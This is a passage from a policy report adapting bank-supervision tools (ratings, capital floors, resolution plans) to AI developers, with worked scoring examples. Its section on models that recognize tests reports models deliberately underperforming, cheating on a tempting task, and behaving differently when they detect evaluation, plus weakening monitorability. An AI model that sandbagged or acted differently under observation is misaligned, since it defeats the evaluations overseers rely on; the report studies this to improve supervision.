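Mehta's central measure defines autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous system, and reach relative to the most widely used one. If every leading lab doubled its models' independence in the same quarter, none of their autonomy scores would change, and that part of the index would miss the kind of shared surge it is meant to detect. The tests of AI agents might detect it. A fixed scale would be safer, even if someone had to extend it every year.

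The index would also lag. One month into the two-month shock, a three-month average would put the doubling time at about 2.8 months, and the hypothetical developer would have only 1.6 months left. Mehta recognizes this and would have the controls tighten as soon as a threshold is crossed, without waiting for the average. A supervisor could get a similar effect more simply by setting the minimum margin in months of growth. A two-month minimum would mean a factor of 1.47 if time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and a factor of 2 if they doubled every two.

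Timing poses a deeper difficulty. In banking, losses follow the boom, so regulators can build up the buffer during the boom and release it when the losses come. For an AI developer, a surge in capability is the boom and the loss at once. A rule that required a larger margin during the surge would apply just as the surge was using the margin up, and the developer could comply only by stopping. That may be the right outcome, but the rule would then be a conditional pause. To get through a surge without stopping, a developer needs a large margin before it begins, which is a reason to set high requirements in calm periods. Mehta would reply, in part, that rules that relax when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government.

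Mehta also raises the objection that such rules could backfire. Developers who know that a surge will trigger stricter controls may rush to reach a milestone before the controls take effect, or hide their progress to avoid them. Averages and gradual steps reduce the reward for rushing because no single date matters much. They do less to prevent concealment, so Mehta relies on strong audit powers and penalties for false reports to address it.

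An industry-wide index weakens the incentive to hide progress. If three labs of equal size make up the index, one that conceals its progress removes only a third of the increase and still faces whatever controls the other two trigger. But a lab that slows down also gets only a third of the benefit.

Developers also have a good reason to keep some information secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. If a public index covered only three or four companies, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn a good deal about the others. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by keeping ratings confidential, and an AI supervisor could collect detailed figures privately and publish only its decision.

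A developer could most easily conceal the capability of models that only its own researchers use, and these matter most to the index. It can't easily charge customers for an ability it hides in a product, but an internal model can speed up research without being shown to customers. An internal model may also look weaker than it is without the company intending this, since Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did worse on tests they recognized. An examiner would therefore need more than test scores. Records of how much computing power the company used for training, and of how much research its AI agents completed, would be harder to disguise.

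## Scoring the components, and how scores are gamed

Every result in the running example depends on estimates, such as the 27-hour time horizon and the elicitation allowance of 1.5. To rate real developers from 1 to 5, a supervisor would need estimates accurate enough to tell a 2 from a 3. Those estimates would also have to stay accurate once a bad score could delay a release, because developers would then have a reason to influence them.

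Mehta's Capability Surge Index would tighten controls when the whole industry speeds up. Mehta has also published the most detailed scheme for scoring individual models, a proposal that no authority uses.

### Three metrics and one model

Mehta illustrates the scheme with Model X, a hypothetical research agent that a leading lab uses internally. Effective compute-at-risk, the measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do, is training compute multiplied by autonomy and reach. Model X took 3 × 10^26 calculations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it can use many tools and work on long tasks but can't release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it also writes to a software pipeline that feeds production systems.

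3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

This best estimate doesn't decide the model's tier. Evaluators also give autonomy a range of 0.55 to 0.85 and reach a range of 0.10 to 0.25, and the score uses the top of both ranges:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X is in it only because of the uncertainty. The range for autonomy is wide because the lab disclosed only part of what the model can access. The lab has a reason to disclose more, since doing so would narrow the range and might lower the score.

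Cumulative red-team hours are the total time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. An hour counts for less if the tester depends on the lab or has limited access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, permission to fine-tune it 0.7, and ordinary outside access 0.2.

| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
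| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours. The lab's own team would have met that requirement alone if every hour counted in full, but the weighted total falls well short.

The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its developer's policies and uses tools with restraint when attackers pressure it or conditions change. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because it consistently refuses a fixed list of hostile prompts but becomes less consistent during long tasks.

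With these results, the lab would have to restrict the model's outgoing network traffic and suspend its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The lab could not add users or tools, and outsiders would have to evaluate the model before it could move to a lower tier. Mehta calls the weights, floors and tier boundaries illustrative and would calibrate them in a pilot.

### Small changes that move the score

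Better calibration could fix the numbers but not how the metrics respond to change. If an evaluator set the top of the range for reach at 0.19 instead of 0.25, effective compute-at-risk would be 4.8 × 10^25 and Model X would leave the strictest tier. It is hard to imagine what evidence could settle whether a model's reach is at most 0.19 or 0.25. Mehta proposes standard tables so that any trained evaluator would assign the same factors. This would make the scores consistent, which matters for fairness, but every evaluator could then make the same mistake.

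A model's score can also fall because of what other companies do, since the scheme scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. Suppose a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as today's leader. The top of Model X's range for autonomy falls from 0.85 to 0.425:

3 × 10^26 × 0.425 × 0.25 = 3.2 × 10^25

Model X would leave the strictest tier and no longer have to meet its floors for testing and robustness, although it could do exactly as much damage as before. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. A moving scale would help a small team of examiners decide which lab to visit first, but the scale has to stay fixed if it is used to decide whether a model needs stricter isolation.

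Multiplying the factors causes a different problem. Suppose a lab trains a model with ten times the compute of Model X and the highest autonomy score, then puts it in a sealed test environment with a reach of 0.01:

3 × 10^27 × 1 × 0.01 = 3 × 10^25

The larger model scores less than half as much as Model X, and the difference depends entirely on one isolation barrier. In the hacking exercises where the internet connection turned out to be open, an evaluator working from the design documents would have rated Claude's reach near zero.

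Mehta anticipates part of this and proposes a small minimum for reach in models above a capability threshold. A minimum of 0.017 would be enough to return the larger model to the strictest tier. But a sealed model with Model X's compute and autonomy at the top of Model X's range would need a minimum of nearly 0.2, which is not small. A supervisor could instead score every sealed model twice, once with the seal and once without it. The second score would show how much depends on the seal, and so how often someone should test it.

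Red-team hours measure effort, not findings. A tester who breaks the model in the first hour and spends the next 399 confirming the result earns the lab as much credit as one who attacks for 400 hours and fails. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model may not be safer and treats the hours as a measure of uncertainty, which is reasonable. But a lab can easily add hours. Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the floor, and the lab's own staff could close that gap with about 1,370 hours of testing, roughly a month's work for eight people. The scheme would discount hours spent on attacks that others have already tried, though someone would have to decide which attacks those were.

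Hours of testing are even harder to interpret when the testing is automated, because nobody knows how many hours of expert work are equivalent to one day of running Anthropic's automated attack system. The number of independent attempts and the share that succeeded would be more informative, and a supervisor could use them to estimate how often an attacker would get through.

The three metrics check one another to some extent. A lab can't escape strict controls by avoiding tests, because a lack of testing itself raises the requirements. But none of the metrics has a track record showing whether models with bad scores later cause more harm.

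### How well bank ratings predict failure

Bank ratings do have such a record. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential data on more than 200,000 examinations of US banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks failed. A bank with a composite score of 5 had a 30% chance of failing within the next three years, compared with 6% for a 4 and almost zero for a 1 or 2. In the year before failure, 70% of failing banks' ratings were 5 and 7% were 1 or 2.

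The study summarizes predictive power with a measure called AUC. If someone picks one bank that will fail and one that won't, AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks the failing bank as riskier. A coin toss would score 50%. The economists compared predictions based on the ratings with predictions based on public accounts, using only information available at the time:

| When the bank fails | Ratings | Public accounts |
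|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96% | 94% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 83% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 78% |

The FFIEC cited this research in its May notice as evidence that ratings predict failure better than balance sheets alone. That is true one year ahead, but over longer periods banks' public accounts predict failure better than examiners' ratings. Correia and colleagues trace much of the difference to fast loan growth. The banks that had grown fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. During the credit boom from 2000 to 2007, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed unusually low.

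A rating of an AI developer's current condition might similarly overlook the risks of rapid growth until little time remained to act on them. Examiners may also hesitate to mark down a successful, fast-growing company. Correia and colleagues suggest that restricting sound, fast-growing banks is especially costly, both economically and politically.

Even the one-year predictions produce many false alarms, because failures are rare. In an average year, about 29 of 10,000 banks would fail. The ratings can identify 75% of them while wrongly flagging just under 1% of the others:

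correct warnings = 75% × 29 = 22

false alarms = 1% × 9,971 = 100

So fewer than one in five flagged banks would fail within the year. That error rate is acceptable if a bad score leads to more frequent examinations, but it would be harder to defend if a bad score stopped a developer's work.

Tomy (2026), however, calls the one-year result "a low bar". A 1960s formula that combines a few accounting ratios predicts corporate bankruptcies a year ahead with 95% accuracy. Examiners might also give a bank a 5 only once its failure is obvious, partly to protect their own reputations. Supervisors also usually decide whether to close a failing bank, so their ratings partly predict their own decisions.

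Examiners also affect banks' public accounts. Correia and colleagues found that a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downward in the quarter after an examination. Such corrections could explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. Without examiners, the accounts might have predicted failure much less well. This may be the most encouraging finding for AI supervision, because examiners who made developers correct their published test results would be useful even if the examiners' own scores added little.

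Examiners also disagree with one another. Economists whose work Tomy discusses attribute 20% to 30% of the variation in ratings to the examiners, although that figure includes private information the examiners had gathered and some statistical noise. Correia and colleagues compared similar banks in the 2008 crisis and found that those with federal examiners early on were rated, on average, about a quarter of a point worse than those with only state examiners. An AI supervisor could measure this disagreement from the start by having two teams score the same developer separately. If their scores often differed by a full point, a five-point scale would be too fine.

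Most of this record concerns the composite score, and the FFIEC found that management had been the most influential component in it, particularly in recent years. The four components this report applies to AI might predict less without the management score. In failing banks, the scores for capital and asset quality worsened along with earnings, while liquidity scores changed more slowly. The FFIEC's December 2026 revision has no record yet. In May the council acknowledged that new definitions might make the ratings less informative, though it thought this unlikely.

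### What a one-in-a-thousand standard means

Past failures also help regulators decide how much capital to require. *Failing Banks* (2025) finds that 15% of US commercial banks in existence between 1935 and 2023 failed. Even this long record has gaps. *Beyond CAMELS ratios* counts 556 failures between 2002 and 2025, more than 90% of them at banks with less than $10 billion in assets. It also warns that models built on one wave of failures work poorly in the next, because banks fail for new reasons. For example, regulators learned little about Silicon Valley Bank's risks from banks that had failed because of bad mortgages.

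International rules let some large banks calculate their own credit risk and set the required capital at a 99.9% standard. In principle, the bank's credit losses in any one year have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding its reserves and required capital. Nobody has a thousand years of loan records, so regulators use a formula to extrapolate from ordinary years to a terrible one:

default rate in the bad year = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

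Here p is the share of borrowers who default in an average year, ρ is how closely their fortunes move together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For company loans with a p of 1%, the rules set ρ at about 0.19, and the bad-year default rate is 14%.

Suppose the toy bank could use this method, and that it loses 45% of the money owed whenever a borrower defaults. Its reserves cover the average year's losses, so its capital has to cover the rest. Leaving aside an adjustment for how long the loans run:

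required capital = (14% − 1%) × 45% × 90 = 5.3

The bank's equity of 8 is enough. But this result is only as reliable as p, ρ and the bell curve, and disasters may be more common than the formula implies. In Correia and colleagues' data, 0.29% of US banks failed in an average year, nearly three times the standard's 0.1%, though most of those banks never used this method.

Nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. By the approximation used earlier for tests of safeguards, showing with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below 0.1% would take:

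3 ÷ 0.1% = 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe

Ten developers would need 300 years, and their models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. Correia and colleagues used records covering about 158,000 bank-years. An AI supervisor could choose a safety margin of 2 by judgment, but could not claim that it gives any particular level of protection.

A supervisor could still check scores against events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as broken filters. If developers with poor asset quality scores had no more broken filters over the next six months than those with good scores, the scores would be worthless. The testing incidents of 2026 suggest that a few years would provide enough events for a rough comparison. But the comparison could not show how closely broken filters are related to catastrophes, whereas regulators know from hundreds of cases that bad loans lead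 to bank failures.

### How banks lowered their risk weights

Once a bank calculates its own risk, it can make itself look safer without changing anything it owns. Under the standard weights, the toy bank had risk-weighted assets of 90 and a capital ratio of 8.9%. With its own model, it converts the required capital into risk-weighted assets by multiplying by 12.5, because the basic international minimum for total capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets (1 ÷ 8% = 12.5):

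5.3 × 12.5 = 66

8 ÷ 66 = 12.1%

Now suppose the bank's analysts estimate that 0.5% of borrowers default in an average year instead of 1%. They might get there by relying on records from good years. The formula gives a bad-year default rate of 9.8%:

(9.8% − 0.5%) × 45% × 90 = 3.8

3.8 × 12.5 = 47

8 ÷ 47 = 17.0%

The ratio has almost doubled from the original 8.9%, though the loans and equity are the same. An examiner would find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. With 200 borrowers, the bank should expect two defaults a year at a default rate of 1% and one at 0.5%, so several years of records could fit either rate.

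Regulators answered with an output floor, part of a package of international rules agreed in 2017. However low a bank's own estimate is, its total risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5% of what the standard method gives. For the toy bank:

72.5% × 90 = 65

8 ÷ 65 = 12.3%

The bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate from 65 to 47. It still gains by lowering it from 90 to 65, which regulators allow because a bank should benefit from measuring its risks well. Mehta lists two related measures: keeping standard methods available alongside banks' own models, and rewriting the rules for trading risk after banks had gamed them.

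Banks also adjust their accounts to avoid particular thresholds. US regulators begin preparing to close a bank when its tangible equity falls below 2% of its assets. Correia and colleagues found that, among weak banks that later corrected their accounts, many had first reported equity just above 2% but were below it in the corrected version. The corrections often followed an examination.

### The same methods at an AI developer

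An AI developer has similar freedom. It could choose narrow tests that miss what its model does best, make little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or set a convenient threshold. Suppose the developer in the running example does all three. Its choice of tasks gives a time horizon of 22 hours instead of 27, its elicitation allowance is 1.2 instead of 1.5, and its threshold is 120 hours instead of 100.

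22 × 1.2 × 1.78 = 47 hours

120 ÷ 47 = 2.55

The margin was 1.39 before. Each change is 20% or less and would be easy to defend alone, but together they raise the months of growth from 1.7 to 4.9. The developer would now pass a test requiring a margin of 2.

Examiners would have trouble telling deliberate gaming from poor work. Anthropic disclosed that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation methods, and the effect on a score would have been the same if it had left them out on purpose. A supervisor shouldn't need to prove intent. It could run its own standard test and limit how far below that result the developer's estimate may fall. No regulator does this for AI. If the standard test gives the original 72 hours, a floor like the banks' would work as follows:

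72.5% × 72 = 52 hours

100 ÷ 52 = 1.92

The supervisor also keeps the threshold at 100 hours, so the developer no longer passes. But it still has 3.4 months of growth left instead of 1.7. A discount of 27.5% is modest for a bank whose loans change slowly, but it gives the hypothetical developer as much time as the whole original margin. The floor for AI should therefore be higher, perhaps 90%, which would allow about two weeks. Developers with better tests than the supervisor's would then gain less from them, which seems acceptable.

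The standard test would have to be good, though. Bank regulators can check their standard risk weights against long records of losses. If the AI supervisor's test brings out only half of a model's abilities, the floor will be far too low, because it is a percentage of the test result. The supervisor would need skilled evaluators of its own and access to a version of the model without safety training.

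Mehta suggests that developers publish both their own score and one based on the standard tables, so that a large difference would stand out. Independent auditors could check how a developer chose its factors, with penalties for serious misstatements. Publishing both scores is probably the cheapest of these measures and could begin voluntarily, but developers would also learn the standard method and could train their models to do well on it. If the robustness score came from a fixed set of prompts, a lab could train Model X on similar ones and raise its score from 0.62 to 0.80 without making the model more reliable elsewhere. The supervisor should keep some tests secret and replace them often.

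### Models that recognize tests

Even a secret test may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may recognize the test and act differently. Bank examiners don't have this problem when they check a loan's payment record. A borrower can lie to them, but the examination doesn't change whether last month's payment arrived.

Whether this raises or lowers the scores is unclear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only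 that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

Another experiment suggests that models can also appear better behaved in tests than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative. The finding may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the model also learned from the added line what the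 benchmark measured.

Recognizing a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Subtracting a fixed amount from every robustness score, much as the elicitation allowance corrects for weak testing, would therefore not correct the scores. Model X scored 0.62 but could deserve 0.75 or 0.50. A correction for one version may also be wrong for the next, as the two Fable models show.

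The alternative is to observe models in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for bad behavior, alongside fixed tests. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Records of real use are the closest thing an AI developer has to a borrower's payment history. But the developer holds these records, so an outside examiner would need access, and they can only show how a model behaves in situations it has already encountered. They also depend on monitors that can catch misbehavior, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the systems the institute tests before release.

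## Losses that no buffer absorbs

Even if evaluators could measure exactly what every model can do, no developer skewed its estimates, and models behaved the same in tests as in use, AI developers would still differ from banks in ways that better tests can't fix. Mehta, whose scheme adapts six mechanisms from bank regulation, lists four such differences. AI has no accounts that must balance, no market that continuously prices a lab's risk and no central bank to step in after a failure, and its capabilities advance in cycles of weeks or quarters instead of years. AI developers and banks also differ in who gets hurt when they fail.

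### People with no claim on the company

The toy bank's owners lose their 8 before depositors or their insurer lose anything. All of them have dealings with the bank. Depositors can leave, and the insurer charges premiums. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have dealt with the model's developer. The survivors could sue, but Trout expects a bankrupt AI start-up would pay its victims only part of what it owed.

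But bank capital also protects third parties. Tarullo explains that bank failures can spread to other banks and leave sound businesses unable to borrow, and that economies may never return to their old growth path after a financial crisis. Regulators consider these losses when they set capital requirements, which are stricter for larger banks. Capital helps a business that could lose its credit line in a crisis only by making the crisis less likely, and doesn't compensate the business if the crisis happens. A safety margin protects the public in the same way.

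The remaining difference is the order of losses. A bank's owners lose everything before its insurer pays anything, so they have some reason to be careful. A developer's model can harm strangers before the developer's owners lose any money, and the owners may never pay for most of the damage. They therefore can't be relied on to choose a wide enough safety margin, and the people at risk need someone to demand it for them. A deposit insurer does this for depositors, and it has its own money at stake. An AI supervisor would have no such stake unless the government had also promised to compensate victims.

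### No common unit

Every loss at a bank comes out of the same equity. If the toy bank lost 3 on bad loans and 1.25 by selling others in a hurry, its 8 would cover both and leave 3.75. Safety margins don't combine like this. Take a model with a margin of 4 in biology, well short of the threshold, and 0.8 in hacking, which is already past it:

(4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 2.4

The average would satisfy a minimum of 2, although the developer has no margin left in hacking and can't transfer any from biology.

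Bank examiners don't average their components either, and the FFIEC conceded in 1996 that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated". An AI supervisor could base the score on the worst danger alone, which would solve the problem in this example. But a developer with one weakness would then score no better than a developer with many. The score could also understate the risk, because dangers can combine. For example, a model that is good at hacking could help someone steal another that is good at biology. The supervisor would still have to look at the separate scores, and a composite would be less informative than it is for a bank.

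A common unit also helps auditors catch errors. The toy bank's assets must equal its deposits plus its equity:

10 + 90 = 92 + 8

If loans worth 3 go bad and the bank records the loss, its equity must also fall by 3 or the accounts won't balance. Mehta points out that there is no such accounting identity for capability. A developer can understate what its model can do without creating a mismatch anywhere else.

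Records of computing power come closest. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, it has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for. If its records cover only 6 million, an examiner can ask about the other 1.2 million. The answer might reveal a hidden training run, but not how capable the resulting model was.

### Harm without a limit

The toy bank can't lose more than its 100 in assets. If it lost 10 on its loans, it would owe depositors 92 and have only 90, so the insurer could pay the missing 2 and pass the bank to a new owner. Nobody could repair the damage from a pandemic this way. Some causes of such damage would also be permanent. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers who publish or leak a model's weights can't shut down the systems that others build with them.

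This contrast between bank losses and AI accidents has exceptions on both sides. A banking crisis can cost society far more than the banks' own assets are worth, and the lost years of growth don't come back. Many AI accidents are limited and reversible. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, the company may be able to restore them from a backup, and the developer can compensate it for the disruption.

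The worst AI harms still require a different standard, because bank regulators accept some failures. As Tarullo explains, a bank that took no risk could hold only government debt, so regulators weigh the harm from failures against the benefits of lending. The 99.9% standard for credit losses reflects a similar tolerance. Suppose ten developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would be:

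1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

A 39% chance of at least one failure in half a century would be excellent for a group of ten banks, but it is far too high for a catastrophe that nobody could undo. An AI supervisor would therefore have to set a much stricter standard for irreversible harms than for harms a developer could repair or pay for.

### What rescues a failing bank

Deposit insurance guarantees up to $250,000 for each depositor at each US bank, so most households have no reason to join a run. As lender of last resort, the central bank also lends to sound banks that are short of cash, so they don't have to sell assets at a loss.

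If a bank cannot be saved, the FDIC, which insures deposits, takes it over in an orderly resolution. It usually finds another bank to take the deposits and many of the loans, often over a weekend, and the owners typically lose their investment. US law also requires regulators to take increasingly strict steps as a bank's capital falls, so they should act before the capital is gone.

In March 2023 even this was not enough, so the government guaranteed the uninsured deposits at two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve lent to others on very favorable terms. Tarullo credits these measures with keeping the crisis short. But with such protection, depositors have little reason to care how much risk their bank takes.

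A public compensation fund could partly fill the role of deposit insurance for AI, but it would pay victims only after the harm. Mehta sees no counterpart to the lender of last resort. Nobody can train skilled evaluators overnight or recall a spreading model the way a central bank can create as much money as a panic requires.

The nearest substitute is Mehta's proposal for standing groups of defenders. Separate groups would handle hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each would have plans ready for isolating networks, revoking access and warning others. They might contain an accident in its first hours, but the US agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators currently have no power to demand reports or enforce a response. For now, a developer would have to rely on its own buffers, while banks also have support from the state.

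### Who would keep a failed developer's model

A developer could run out of money while its most dangerous model still worked. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the weights might be among the most valuable assets its creditors could sell. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that establishing what the company owned would be hard, because AI systems combine proprietary code with licensed components and outside services. Another law firm, Baker Donelson, says a company might need others' consent or a regulator's clearance to transfer its weights, and calls this area of law "largely uncharted". The first prominent case of the current cycle is the liquidation of the parent of Builder.ai, which helped customers build apps and was not a frontier developer.

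Meanwhile, someone would have to guard the weights, even as the company cut costs and its security staff looked for other jobs. Anyone who stole the weights would not face the legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

Another developer could buy the model and hire the team, which would be the option most like a bank resolution. The people who understood the safeguards could keep running them, although the industry would become more concentrated. A government agency could take custody of the model instead, but it would need the staff and security to protect the weights, and it might be tempted to use the model itself.

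*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that deleting the model would not resolve the problem. Developers train frontier models on many machines and save numerous copies during training, and nobody can reliably verify that every copy is gone. The paper therefore proposes monitoring the developer's computers to check that nobody is running the model. Monitoring would be harder after a bankruptcy, because the chips might have new owners and the staff would have left.

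A sale to an approved buyer therefore seems the best option, but only if someone has planned it in advance. Large banks must write living wills, which are plans for their own orderly failure. Mehta's version for AI is a plan for safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models. It could also list every known copy of the weights, name acceptable buyers and set aside money for security. If guarding the weights cost $30 million a month and a sale took six months, the developer would need a reserve of $180 million. No regulator requires this, but unguarded weights are one catastrophic risk that cash could do a lot to reduce.

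The plan should also cover a developer that is still rich but has neither a safety margin nor working safeguards. Bank regulators can close a bank that has run out of capital even if it is still paying its bills. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company kept the weights. Withdrawing a model from sale would not be enough if a supervisor no longer trusted the developer to hold it.

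### The missing market price

Investors can charge a risky bank more to borrow, and large depositors can withdraw their money, which economists call market discipline. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but their price is a poor measure of safety. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so the price leaves out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to others.

AI supervisors may not be missing much, because market discipline is unreliable at banks too. Silicon Valley Bank reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. Analysts knew about the losses on its bonds, but Tarullo writes that large depositors seem to have been mostly unconcerned until the bank announced that it needed capital. Citing the economist Gary Gorton, Tarullo explains that people treat deposits as money and don't investigate the bank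 until something alarms them. The run that follows comes too late to be a useful warning.

Supervisors could still use a market price to check their own ratings. If a bank's bonds fall sharply while its rating stays at 2, examiners have reason to review the rating. Mehta would require labs to publish their use of computing power, safety test results and number of incidents, so that competitors and the public could put pressure on them. This would make some bad scores harder to ignore, but it would not produce a price. Insurers' quotes for catastrophic coverage would be closer to a market price, if insurers sold enough of it to have an informed view.

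### When several developers fail together

A rating of one company can miss dangers that the company shares with others. First Republic Bank had a smaller share of uninsured deposits than Silicon Valley Bank and less exposure to interest rates. It still failed, more than a month after Silicon Valley Bank did, because depositors saw a resemblance between the two and withdrew their money. Tarullo thinks First Republic might have survived if the earlier failures had not happened.

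AI developers may share actual weaknesses as well as a resemblance. Mehta's list of links between them includes common model designs, software for running agents, outside tools and staff who move between labs. A single flaw could therefore affect several developers with good individual scores. The table compares three developers that each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year:

| | Three unrelated weaknesses | One shared weakness |
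|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 27% | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 10% |

Bank supervisors worry most about simultaneous failures, because when only one bank fails, healthy banks can take it over and continue lending. Simultaneous failures are also the main concern for AI accidents that developers can contain. If only one developer's safeguards fail, the others can lend it experts or offer its customers a safer model.

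But if a single failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the first row matters more, because three developers with unrelated weaknesses create three separate chances of disaster. Diversity among developers is therefore not always safer, and a supervisor would need to know which kind of harm a shared weakness could cause.

Mehta's coordinator would look for patterns that no single lab could see. It would raise an alarm if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more labs within a reporting period, or if several labs crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nine days apart that models under test had broken into real systems, which is the kind of pattern a coordinator should notice. But Mehta concedes that regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure the connections between banks, and that no equivalent data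 exists for AI.

### Whether ratios create false assurance

Mehta also raises a broader objection to borrowing from bank regulation. The proposed metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors to exercise judgment, and the agency that would run the scheme currently has little inclination to enforce it. Ratios and tiers might make the system look more rigorous than it is. Mehta replies that the scheme borrows the function of bank rules rather than their form, and that pilot exercises could prove its metrics wrong.

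That reply is good for a pilot but weaker once a developer's permission to release a model depends on a score, because people would rely on the number even if its designer had called it provisional.

Banks have the same problem despite their long records. An environmental agency can measure the pollution from a factory, but Tarullo points out that regulators can't observe whether a bank has a 1% chance of failing, so they have to use capital and liquidity as substitutes. He quotes the Basel Committee's warning, in a report on the 2023 bank failures, that rules can give supervisors and the public "false comfort" and discourage supervisors from acting until a bank breaks one.

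Avoiding numbers would not solve this, because a developer could then claim that its model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold without anyone being able to calculate how wrong the claim was. In the running example, the outside tester could show that the elicitation allowance should have been 2.5 instead of 1.5 because the developer had written down an estimate. Examiners can check a documented number, and a company will find it harder to change its assumptions unnoticed.

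The supervisor could reduce false assurance by reporting a range instead of a single figure. The hypothetical developer's margin of 1.39 is much less reassuring when the report also shows that the true margin might be 0.83.

A supervisor could also act on bad scores without exempting developers with good scores from further examination. Developers would gain less from scoring well, but that seems acceptable. A forced estimate is better than none as long as nobody treats it as proof of safety.

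### What critics of bank supervision imply

Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, concludes that bank supervision is necessary and usually fairly effective, but prone to occasional and sometimes spectacular failure. Some of the causes are political. In 2006, regulators proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with large losses on such loans. An AI supervisor that tried to delay a popular model before anything had gone wrong could meet similar resistance.

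Banks complain when examiners demand too much, but the public rarely learns that examiners missed something until a bank fails. Expertise is scarce too. The FDIC struggled to staff its team at Signature Bank, which also failed in 2023, and an AI supervisor would have to compete for experts with the companies it supervised.

Even diligent leaders can make supervision worse. Tarullo describes how they give examiners lists of priorities, which examiners work through to protect their careers. An examiner who pursues a new concern risks neglecting something on the list or having superiors dismiss the concern. As the list grows, examiners have less time to look for dangers nobody has anticipated.

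The FFIEC's proposed revision of CAMELS could make this problem worse. Under the 1996 text, examiners' assessments are "not limited to" the listed factors. In May, the council proposed letting examiners consider other factors only in exceptional circumstances or when business practices change, and requiring them to explain why (Federal Register, 2026). That might suit banks, whose main ways of failing are well known. Examiners of AI developers would need more freedom, because a checklist written in 2025 might easily have left out whether test environments were connected to the internet.

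Supervisors who look only at financial condition may also miss early warnings. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year, while its capital ratio still looked healthy. An AI rating based only on capital, asset quality, liquidity and market sensitivity could miss a similar vacancy at a developer.

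Tarullo acknowledges that banks have a point when they complain about excessive attention to procedures, but calls the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". Supervisors can demand needless paperwork from a bank and still miss a serious danger there.

A new AI supervisor might also lack independence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down protections against dismissal for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. Regulators may be reluctant to slow an industry the president favors if the president can dismiss them.

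Mehta worries about the opposite problem, that a government might use safety powers to punish companies or force them to install backdoors. Mehta would limit the use of reported data, allow companies to challenge decisions in court and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. These measures would do more to prevent abuse than leniency.

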